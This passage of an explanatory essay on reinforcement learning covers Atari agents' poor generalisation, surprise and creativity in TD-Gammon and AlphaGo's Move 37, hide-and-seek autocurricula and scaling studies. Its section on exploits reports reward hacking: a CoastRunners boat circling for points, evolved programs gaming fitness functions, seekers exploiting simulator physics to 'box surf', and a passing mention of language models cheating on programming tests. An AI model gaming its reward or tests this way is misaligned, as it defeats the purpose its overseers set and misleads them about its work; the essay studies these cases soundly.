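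A difference in experience weakens the comparison with people. Someone who adapts to a new version of a game after half an hour has a lifetime of experience with balls, walls and holes, while the agent has only seen Breakout. Their different results show that the person has more general knowledge, but not that the person would have learned it from Breakout alone. Kansky and colleagues' system had a similar head start, since it began with the world already divided into objects.

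Some agents also stayed above human level on average. Despite its large losses, IMPALA's average across all the variations that Blüml and colleagues tested was above expert level. An agent that scores five times as much as an expert can lose half its points and still be far ahead. The average also leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a total collapse on a few games would hardly affect it. The remaining score is what matters for predicting how well the agent will play, but the drop matters more for judging what it has learned, because the games had become easier.

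### Varied training and larger networks

The failure persists with newer software. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, so that an agent can play 100 million steps in under an hour. They trained PPO agents on 15 unmodified games, including Breakout, and tested them on modified versions without further training. Performance mostly fell and rarely improved. These results show that the problem remains when agents train only on the original games, but they leave open whether a better kind of training would fix it.

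More varied training might teach an agent what a tunnel is. *When Listening Becomes Easier* says that more data reduces shortcut learning only when it adds the relevant variation. For tunnels, that would mean walls with gaps in many places. Another million games with the gap in the usual column would add very little. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a wider range of goals and starting conditions within one world makes an agent generalise better in that world, though it does not test this on Breakout.

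*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the size and design of the network. It used 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents trained on 200 levels, or 500 in a harder setting, and then played levels drawn from the full range, nearly all of them new. The researchers varied the image resolution and the width of the network, and compared two designs. The standard design, like the DQN, gives each screen position its own weights, so its connecting layer roughly triples in size when the image goes from 64 to 112 pixels across. The alternative first averages each filter's output over the whole screen, so its connecting layer stays the same size.

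With each design at its best settings, the averaging network scored 28 percent higher than the standard one. Sharper pictures improved both designs in the harder setting, but in the easier one they mostly failed to help the standard network, despite its extra weights. So a larger network did not reliably generalise better, and loosening the tie between weights and screen positions helped more. It is hard to guess whether this change would help with tunnels, because averaging makes it easier to detect that there is a gap somewhere, but a player also has to know where to aim.

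None of these studies ran the experiment that would answer the question for Breakout. Researchers would train agents with networks of several sizes on walls with gaps in random columns, leaving out a few columns, and then repeat the nearly-finished-tunnel test on the columns left out. If an agent also finished tunnels there, it would have learned something about tunnels; otherwise, it would just have learned to favour more columns.

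## What makes a learned strategy surprising

The tunnel strategy in Breakout surprised people, although the agents that use it probably have no general concept of a tunnel. A strategy can evidently be surprising without showing much understanding. What a surprising strategy shows depends on who was surprised and why.

### Surprise depends on who is watching

A strategy is surprising to an observer who would have given it a low probability beforehand. Information theory puts a number on this, measured in bits:

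surprise = −log₂(probability the observer gave to what happened)

Surprise can be measured by how improbable an outcome seemed beforehand. An outcome that seemed to have an even chance carries 1 bit of surprise, and one that seemed to have a chance of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 formal definitions, including this one. Some of the others measure how much an event changes the observer's beliefs. All of them depend on the observer's expectations, so the same strategy can surprise one observer more than another.

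As *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) objects, the formula treats "unlikely" as if it meant "unexpected". Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but people are rarely surprised by the one they see.

If a strategy only had to be absent from all recorded play to be surprising, almost every professional game of Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory, would contain a surprise. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They identified the move at which each game's sequence first became new to the record. By move 21, 99 percent of openings were new.

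Before Go programs overtook humans, the new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

It therefore makes more sense to ask how likely the observer thought a *kind* of outcome was, such as "the agent finds a better opening than the experts know" or "the agent gets a high score without finishing the race". The answer still varies with the observer. Designers are often easier to surprise than experts in the game, because someone who builds a learning program for 49 games may not be good at any of them.

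### Known strategies found again

The Breakout tunnel surprised the designers, although anyone who had read Atari's manual could have expected it. Kumaran and Hassabis themselves suggested that a person learning Breakout might work out how to give up immediate points for a higher total.

The same program also came up with a strategy in Seaquest, a submarine game, that its designers had never considered, according to *HAL wins*, an Associated Press news report (Borenstein, 2015). Volodymyr Mnih told Borenstein it was "fun to see computers discover things that you didn't figure out yourself". Borenstein doesn't describe the strategy, so we can't tell whether Seaquest players already used it.

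A rediscovery of this kind may reveal more about the game than about the agent. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained a network with nearly the same layout as the DQN's by a very different method, an evolution strategy, which uses no action values or discounting. The program makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and plays one game with each. It then moves the original network's weights towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies and repeats the process.

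The best Breakout player this process produced also made a hole at one side of the wall and shot the ball through it. The player was unreliable, and from some starting conditions it lost quickly with only a few points. But two training methods with little in common had found the same trick, presumably because it scores so well in Breakout. A designer who had studied the game could reasonably have expected it.

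### TD-Gammon's openings

Experts are harder to surprise, but a backgammon program surprised them in the early 1990s. In backgammon, two players roll dice to race their pieces, called checkers, around a board. If a player lands on an opponent's checker that is standing alone, that checker goes back to the start.

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a network that learned backgammon by self-play, choosing the moves for both sides. The network estimated the expected result of each position, and the program made the legal move that led to the position with the highest estimate. Training shifted each estimate towards the one that followed it, and the last estimate towards the actual result of the game. DQN later used the same principle to set its training targets.

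For some 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting". They used the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point, where it was likely to get hit but would quickly build a strong position if it survived. TD-Gammon preferred to move one of its two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published its analysis in 1992. A few top players tried the new move and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition. (It came back for the 2-1 roll in 2006.)

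A second example comes from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon later recommended moving two of the four checkers differently, which experts would have rejected. By its own analysis, the alternative play was better by nearly a tenth of a point, where an ordinary win is worth one point.

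That analysis was a rollout, in which the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and compares the average results. Using TD-Gammon to check its own recommendations is somewhat circular, because a flaw in its play could bias the rollout as well. Tesauro reported that experts still trusted its rollouts almost completely, and the tournament wins are separate evidence for the opening.

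TD-Gammon could depart from expert opinion because it did not learn from expert games. Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from them and reached only a strong intermediate level. The dice also helped by forcing the network into positions it might otherwise never have learned about. But TD-Gammon still relied on some human knowledge. A version that saw only the raw board just matched Neurogammon, and the versions that challenged champions also received hand-designed descriptions of the position, such as the strength of a blockade.

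As with the Breakout tunnel, the game itself may explain part of the result. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair developed a competitive backgammon player by simple hill-climbing, without any reinforcement learning.

### Move 37

The most famous surprise in the field is a Go move. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo, playing black, made a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge, further out than usual. Players generally thought this gave the opponent too much territory along the side.

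Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the match, wrote for the American Go Association that the move "really took me by surprise". Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said it went "against all conventional teaching", in a quotation published by Google Arts & Culture. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply.

Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, or about 13 bits of surprise. Part of AlphaGo itself made this estimate, so the program played a move that it rated as very unlikely for a human. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published about six weeks before the match, explained how that could happen.

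AlphaGo's policy network learned to imitate people by training on 30 million positions from an internet Go server. It correctly predicted the human's next move 57 percent of the time in positions it had not seen. The developers then made a copy and improved it by self-play, rewarding it only for winning. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. It also supplied the training data for a value network, which learned to predict the winner from a position. So AlphaGo had one network that estimated what a person would play and another that estimated who would win, and the move rated most likely for a person could differ from the one rated most likely to win.

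A search brought them together. AlphaGo simulated many possible continuations, and at each step followed the move with the highest total of

action value + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to (probability from the policy network) / (1 + number of visits so far)

At the end of each simulated line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, cruder playout to the end of the game. It used this average to update the action values of all the moves along the line. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most.

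A low human probability therefore delays the search from trying a move but does not rule the move out. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 50 percent, the unlikely move has a probability of 0.01 percent, and their action values are equal. The favourite's bonus falls to the level of the untried move's bonus only when 0.5 / (1 + visits) = 0.0001, which takes about 5,000 visits. The search can then try the unlikely move. If that move keeps leading to better positions, its action value rises and the search returns to it more often. Move 37 must have done well enough against the other moves to end up with the most visits.

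In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), the software developer Katherine Bailey argues that the value network was mostly responsible for the move. She reasons that the fast playouts also imitated human moves, so the high value must have come from self-play. That seems likely, although even crude playouts can sometimes reveal that a position is good. She also concludes that the move was not inevitable, because another training run might never have explored such moves and the search might never have tried this one.

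The move was good, but people have exaggerated its effect on the game. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, pointed out that it made sense of some odd moves AlphaGo had played earlier, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the stronger program KataGo would have played one exchange first and then the same move. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, calls the move "pivotal", but later programs' estimates of who is winning barely change over the move and the next few replies, and they rate Lee's answer as sound.

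KataGo also shows how much the surprise depended on human habits. A recent version of its network, which learned from self-play, gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before any search, or only about 2 bits of surprise.

Odds of 1 in 10,000 are also less remarkable than they sound. A typical Go position has around 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, they would add up to 2 percent, and a player who chose moves according to the network's probabilities would make one of them about every 50 moves, though most would be blunders. Move 37 was unusual because it was both improbable and good, but a human also played such a move. Google gave Lee's move 78 in the fourth game the same odds, and it led to his only win of the match.

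AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from self-play without any human games, so its search did not have to override preferences learned from human play. Grandmasters also picked up ideas from its games, especially about sacrificing pieces for lasting pressure.

### Was it creative?

Lee said the move changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought was a machine that merely calculated probabilities. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he said in a statement that Google DeepMind quotes.

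A common definition supports him. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, count something as creative if it is both original and effective, whatever produced it. Move 37 was original by the standards of professional play, and stronger programs also rate it as a good move. Human players also seem to have learned from such moves. Shin and colleagues found that professionals' decisions improved markedly after 2016, after changing little in the previous 66 years. The improvement also appeared in moves that differed from a superhuman program's first choice, so the players had not just memorised the program's answers.

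Demis Hassabis had set a higher standard for creativity the year before, when he told Borenstein that the Atari program was not creative but was "figuring out something that already existed in the world", and that creativity would mean inventing its own computer game. By that standard, AlphaGo was not creative either, since people supplied both the game and the goal of winning it. Bailey questions whether AlphaGo's new moves were surprising. She writes that after AlphaGo had played millions of games against itself, it would have been stranger if it had learned only the kinds of moves that people already played.

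The disagreement is mostly over whether creativity includes choosing the problem. If it does, Lee's move 78 was not creative either, because he didn't invent Go. Few people would accept that, so it seems fair to call both moves creative solutions to a problem someone else had set. This definition also covers some rather silly behaviour, so calling a move creative in this sense is only modest praise.

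### Exploits

An exploit earns reward through a flaw in the environment or the scoring. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The developers wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it still scored 20 percent higher than human players.

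Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's circling to a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping is safe if it is "potential-based", roughly meaning that the agent gains reward for reaching a better position and loses the same amount for going back, so a full circle earns nothing. In CoastRunners the agent kept its points each time round, so circling was the better policy under its reward. The designers were surprised because they had misjudged which behaviour that reward favoured.

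Chrabaszcz and colleagues' evolution strategy found a stranger flaw in Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of platforms. It completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, when the previous record for a program was around 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers of Q*bert had not known about the bug, although they had worked on a different version of the game.

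Another of the program's tricks was to jump off the platform next to an enemy so that the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the program lost a life this way but earned enough points to win one back, so it could repeat the trick indefinitely. Lehman and colleagues say that a bug stopped the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the trick was a clever use of the rules and didn't depend on a bug.

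Lehman and colleagues collected many more cases, all from digital evolution, in which a program makes varied copies of candidate designs, scores them with a "fitness function" and breeds from the best. Digital evolution doesn't use action values, but like reinforcement learning, it favors whatever scores well, by any available means.

| Experiment | What the researchers scored | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
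| Virtual creatures (Karl Sims) | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over |
| Repair of a faulty sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list |
| Braking an aircraft on a carrier | Low stress on the aircraft and pilot | A force so large that the computer recorded it as zero |
| Five-in-a-row tournament on an endless board | Wins | A move so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed |

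Most of these strategies are obvious once explained. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes people overestimate how predictable an event was, so a reader may underestimate how surprised the researchers were.

Sometimes a strategy is surprising only because people had a different solution in mind. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and wondered whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers smoothly towards its target. Many of the robots instead spun towards the light in loops. When the researchers analysed the possible settings, they found that a huge share of them produced spinning, while the smooth design needed a delicate balance. Random variation was therefore always much more likely to produce spinning.

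Exploits have kept turning up in newer systems, from simulated hide-and-seek players that "surf" on top of boxes to language models that cheat on programming tests.

### Surprise is a poor measure of ability

Surprise is a poor measure of ability, because a player with little skill can find a surprising strategy. The five-in-a-row player described above surprised people by naming a square extremely far away. This took no skill at the game, and it would have failed against a program with a fixed board.

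AlphaGo, by contrast, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in their first game, and Redmond found nothing in its play that he would call original. It was "just plainly strong", he wrote for the American Go Association. The earlier match against Fan Hui had made a similar impression. AlphaGo won all five games, and an expert quoted by Scientific American said that "you couldn't tell which was which". AlphaGo is far more capable than the five-in-a-row player, but its strong, ordinary moves would rank far below the memory crash for surprise.

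Exploits can still take skill. The boat in CoastRunners had to time its circles in the lagoon so that it reached the targets as they reappeared. But we have to look at the behaviour itself to see this skill, because the designers would have been just as surprised if no timing had been needed.

If a strategy surprises experts because it is new to them, the agent can't simply have copied it from them. AlphaGo began by imitating people and might have remained a fast, accurate imitator, but Move 37 is good evidence that it went beyond imitation. The evidence of its strength comes from its results against Lee and later analysis of its moves, and would be nearly the same if every move had looked conventional.

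### Why a list of anecdotes gives no rate

Learning programs may surprise their makers all the time, but we can't tell from these stories, because researchers choose which runs to publish. They film and publish the run in which a boat catches fire and still wins, but have no reason to publish the hundreds in which a boat goes round the course or fails to learn anything.

A list of surprising strategies doesn't show how often training runs produce them. A list of 100 could come from 1,000 runs, if one in ten was surprising, or from a million runs, if one in 10,000 was. Someone deciding how closely to watch the next run would want to know which is true.

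Lehman and colleagues report that they asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits", which they present as 32 anecdotes. These figures don't measure how often evolution surprises people, because nobody counted the uneventful experiments.

Lehman and colleagues say that most surprising results are never published, because researchers treat them as bugs and fix them. A published list may therefore leave out most of the surprises as well as most of the unsurprising runs, and it is hard to say which omission is larger.

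The Q*bert bug shows how much the runs left out of a video can matter. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three five-hour training runs on the game with their chosen settings. The three networks averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, so only the first can have been exploiting the bug for its million points. Even that network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. Someone who watches only the video would not know that the exploit worked in just 8 of the three networks' 90 test games.

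A single anecdote can still prove that something is possible. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, researchers were evolving ways for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, sorted by how much each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot could not walk without its feet touching the ground, until evolution produced one that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. To learn how often such surprises happen, they would have had to write down their expectations before each run and count all the runs, including the ones that went as expected.

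## Hide-and-seek: surprise, scale and transfer measured together

Few studies record both what the agents did and what the researchers expected. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) recorded both in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, which describes agents they trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. They also repeated the training run, varied its scale and tested whether the agents' skills carried over to other tasks, so we can compare surprise, scale and transfer within a single experiment. They described their expectations only afterwards, so hindsight may have affected that part of the account.

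### The game

One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated arena with randomly generated rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab a nearby object and drag it, or lock an object in place so that only the agent's team can unlock it. Agents receive the position, speed and size of whatever is in view, plus readings from range sensors, rather than pixels.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent receives any reward. At each step after that, each hider receives a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents lose reward for straying too far outside the play area, but they receive none for touching a box or a ramp.

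The hiders therefore have to prepare during steps that give no reward. Baker and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.998, so a reward 96 steps away keeps 83 percent of its value, compared with 38 percent under the Breakout agent's factor of 0.99.

The agents learned by self-play, using PPO, the same training method as the *ToyBox* agents. One network controlled both teams, and each player had a 5 percent chance of using an older version of it. One team's gain is the other's loss, so each improvement gives the opponents a new problem. Locking away a ramp is a waste of time until the seekers learn to use one. After that, locking it away can change the hiders' reward from −1 to +1 for the rest of the game. Researchers call the resulting series of increasingly hard tasks, which the players create for one another, an autocurriculum.

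### Six stages

Baker and colleagues identified six stages. The totals below are approximate, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | Strategy | Total games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers follow | From the start |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together, or against walls, and shelter inside | 25 million |
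| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

The seekers learned to use ramps 75 million games after the hiders learned to build forts, and the hiders needed only another 10 million to respond. The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last stage, since it seemed to leave the seekers with no way in. Box surfing emerged 270 million games later, more than twice as many games as all the earlier stages combined. Anyone who had stopped training at 300 million games would have had good reason to think that no new strategies would emerge.

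Seekers can't climb onto a box without a ramp, but they can still use a ramp that has been locked in place. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves. The box moves with it because an agent in the simulation moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. A person couldn't move a real crate this way, because their feet would push the crate backwards as hard as their hands pulled it forwards.

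Baker and colleagues listed surfing among the ways their agents exploited inaccuracies in the environment. It also took skill, because the seeker gained nothing until it had carried out several actions in the right order. The flaw that allowed it had been there from the first game, but seekers presumably had little use for it until the hiders blocked the easier way in.

The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned the defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. The last stage would therefore not have shown up in a graph of the reward alone. The researchers identified the stages by measuring how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

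In two further training runs with different random starting weights, the early changes appeared at very similar times, but the timing of the later ones varied more. The figures for box surfing and the defence against it are therefore less dependable than those for forts and ramps.

In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward by collecting food that the hiders had to protect. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This time the strategy relied on the rules, which allowed the pushing, rather than on a flaw in the physics.

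### Batch size, network size and experience

Baker and colleagues used a default batch of 64,000 chunks, each ten consecutive steps long. That is 640,000 steps, 20,000 times as many as the Breakout agent's batch of 32. But their network had 1.6 million weights, slightly fewer than the Breakout agent's.

With these settings, the agents needed 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. This is somewhat more than the 110 million games implied by the account of the stages. Halving the batch to 32,000 made training slower but hardly changed the number of games required. With batches of 16,000 and 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence. According to OpenAI's announcement, this was "in the allotted number of episodes", so the smaller batches may have made learning much slower rather than impossible.

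Noise is one plausible reason for the threshold. If the chunks are independent, the random error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the batch from 32,000 to 16,000 chunks raises the error by about 41 percent. That might be enough to hide a weak signal, such as the benefit of moving a ramp that a seeker would not have used until much later in the game.

The batch-size comparison demonstrated a threshold for ramp defence, a strategy the researchers had expected, but it didn't extend to box surfing, which surprised them. Box surfing is only known to have needed a great deal of experience.

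Network size seems to have mattered less. According to VentureBeat, increasing the network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million weights, nearly 12 times as many, improved sample efficiency by a factor of 2.2, so the agents needed fewer than half as many games. The larger network usefully sped up learning, but there is no sign of a size below which the strategies fail to appear.

A change unrelated to scale could also stop progress. PPO trains a second network to estimate the return, and Baker and colleagues gave this network information about the whole arena, including objects hidden from the agents. When they limited its input to what an agent could see, the agents never got past ramp use on the same compute budget.

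The environment also affected how many stages appeared. In a simpler version with fixed interior walls, two boxes and one ramp, only the first four did. Less variety may be only part of the reason. Nobody can lock the ramp in this version, so the hiders drag it into their room and shut the door, leaving the seekers without a ramp for climbing onto a box.

In another variant, food kept reappearing at random within a central square, and the hiders could earn extra reward by enclosing the whole square. Modest increases in the square's size made this harder to learn. When its sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to enclose it after 15 billion samples of experience. At a fifth, they needed 45 billion. At a quarter, they built a small fort instead and ignored the food.

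### Reaching the same strategies with less experience

The number of games required also depends on the training method. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors that rewards a player only for winning *n* rounds in a row. Random play succeeds once in 3ⁿ attempts, or once in 59,049 for ten rounds. If training can start from the last round and work backwards, the experience needed grows only in proportion to *n*.

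Their method applies the same idea to harder games. It saves positions from earlier play and starts new games from the ones where the agents' value estimates are changing quickly or disagree. On the simpler version of hide-and-seek, with two hiders and one seeker, it produced all four stages with half the experience ordinary self-play needed.

Agents can learn a single strategy with far less experience when they train on it alone. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) trained one seeker to use a ramp to get into a room with a hider that never moved. After 25 million steps, the best method succeeded 99.7 percent of the time, and the others succeeded 6 to 77 percent of the time. In the full game, ramp use appeared after about 24 billion steps, nearly a thousand times as many. The isolated task is easier in several ways, so the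 ratio is only a rough guide. Still, the agents in the full game probably needed much of their experience to create a situation where a ramp was worth using.

Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, report chasing and fort building with a batch of only 3,072. This does not test the batch-size threshold, which concerned ramp defence. They also say that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps instead of 25 million, but the original figure was 25 million *games*, each of 240 steps. Their agents could fly and trained on a hand-made series of levels. The agents also got a reward for blocking a door or window, so their fort building was not an unplanned strategy.

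A proper test should now be practical. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game to run at 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics processor. Based on the simulator's speed and preliminary training experiments, they estimated that the 115 billion steps needed to reach all the stages would take about a day and a half, and that forts and ramps would appear in under four hours. At that speed, researchers could repeat the small-batch runs many times and let them go on for much longer.

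### Five tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues then gave their agents five new single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions as the game. They trained the hide-and-seek network further and compared it with two others, one that started from random weights and one first trained on count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. For object counting, they froze each network and trained only a small addition to read the answer from its memory.

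| Test | Task | Hide-and-seek agents' result |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Watch six boxes move out of sight and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration baseline |
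| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as random weights, reached slightly more slowly |

The shelter result is the most striking, because hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. The tasks differ in that a hider in the game shelters itself, often with teammates, while a lone agent in the test has to build around an object. But these agents had no head start on the test, though a person who could do one task would expect a head start on the other.

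Baker and colleagues suggested that the agents' skills were "entangled", meaning roughly that further training could not easily separate what the network had learned about placing boxes from the rest of the game. They conjectured that the three gains came from reusing the network's way of representing objects and places, and that the other two tests would have required reusing whole skills.

This is plausible, but the tests can't establish it. Before each one, the researchers replaced the weights in the network's final layer with random ones, so the agent had to relearn how to turn the network's internal results into actions, and that alone could have hidden a skill. The differences were also small, and each average came from only three training runs, or six for the blueprint task, so some of the rankings could be due to chance.

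Comparing agents from the six stages is more informative. Scores on lock and return rose steadily, and agents from the last stage did 20 percent better than those from the first. Stage made little difference on the two construction tasks, where agents that had never used a tool did about as well as agents that had mastered forts, ramps and surfing. On object counting, agents from the first stage beat every baseline, but later ones lost the ability. Every agent had the same layer replaced, so the replacement can't easily explain why memory for places improved with training while building did not.

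Quanta Magazine quotes the computer scientist Marc Toussaint asking whether such work aims to fit agents to "one particular niche" or to produce the general problem-solving of humans and higher animals. These results look much more like a niche, though a wider one than that of the Breakout agents. Hide-and-seek agents had to build forts in randomly generated arenas, so memorising a single layout would not have been enough. Although they had trained with at most three hiders, they coped with four to six, and with extra ramps and boxes, without further training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, even though these additions made hiding harder. However, the agents had no head start when the goal changed from hiding themselves to enclosing a cylinder.

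## Abilities that appear only above a certain scale

In hide-and-seek, agents learned ramp defence only with large batches, but nobody found a network size below which a strategy failed to appear. Researchers have reported many such size thresholds in language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" and that therefore could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The claim about extrapolation needs separate evidence, because testing it requires several smaller models to extrapolate from.

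Scale here means training compute and the number of weights. Wei and colleagues did not plot abilities against the amount of training data, because many developers train every size of a language model on the same number of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at smaller sizes and well above chance at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues call the threshold "not an immutable property" of an ability, and better training data, for example, might lower it.

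### The Breakout tunnel does not qualify

The published evidence does not show that the Breakout tunnel strategy appears only above a certain scale, because the 2015 researchers trained networks of only one size. If a size threshold exists, it is at or below the agent's 1.7 million weights.

Wei and colleagues compared separate models, not earlier and later stages of a single training run, so their definition doesn't directly cover an agent that found the tunnel only after more training. Even if we count training compute as scale, we have no evidence for the second part of the definition. Nobody measured how often the agent tunnelled earlier in training, so we can't say whether a trend was already visible.

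### How the 1,024-layer agents learned

Much better evidence comes from simulated robots. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents with networks of 4 to 1,024 layers. Most reinforcement learning at the time used two to five. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The agents are goal-conditioned, meaning that the policy receives a goal along with its observation of the current state. The goal might be a spot on the floor that a simulated humanoid has to reach. The agent receives no demonstrations and no partial reward for getting closer.

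Early in training, an agent almost never reaches the goal it was given. The training procedure takes a situation that the agent reached later in the same run and treats it as if it had been the goal, so even a failed run provides examples of how to reach some goal.

The critic learns from these examples with two networks. One turns a situation and an action into 64 numbers, which work like the coordinates of a point, and the other does the same for a goal. The closer the two points are, the higher the score, and a high score means that the action is likely to lead to the goal. During training, the critic has to pick out the goal that really followed an action from a batch that otherwise contains goals from other runs. Its loss, known as a contrastive objective, is

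loss = −log( e^(score of the true goal) / sum of e^(score) over all goals in the batch )

With a batch size of 512, a critic that scores every goal equally gives the true goal a probability of 1 in 512, for a loss of 6.2. If it scores the true goal 5 points higher than every other goal, the probability rises to about 22 percent and the loss falls to 1.5. The actor then learns to choose the actions that the critic scores highest for its given goal.

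The DQN's targets contained its own estimates, but in contrastive learning the right answer is whatever actually happened later in the run.

Very deep networks also need help to train at all. Training calculates each layer's adjustment by passing an error signal backwards from the output, and each layer multiplies the signal by some factor. If that factor were 0.9, about 66 percent of the signal would survive 4 layers and 0.1 percent would survive 64. A residual connection is a shortcut around a block of layers, so that

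output of the block = input + change computed by the block

The error signal can then travel back along the shortcut without shrinking. Wang and colleagues put a shortcut around every four layers. They also used layer normalisation, which keeps each layer's outputs in a steady range, and results were much worse without it. According to Latent Space's *[NeurIPS Best Paper] 1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, notes to a podcast interview with the researchers, their first attempt to double the depth made performance worse. After they doubled the depth again and added residual connections and layer normalisation, performance in one environment rose sharply.

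### What changed with depth

Wang and colleagues scored each agent by how many of 1,000 time steps it spent near its goal. "Ant" in the table is a four-legged robot.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 times |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 times |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 times |
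| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 times |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times, which leaves out the extremes. The largest ratio, in the Humanoid Big Maze, is the least impressive because the agent still spends only 6 percent of its time near the goal. The 4-layer agent could already do the tasks in the first two rows fairly well, so the gains there are ordinary improvements rather than emergent abilities.

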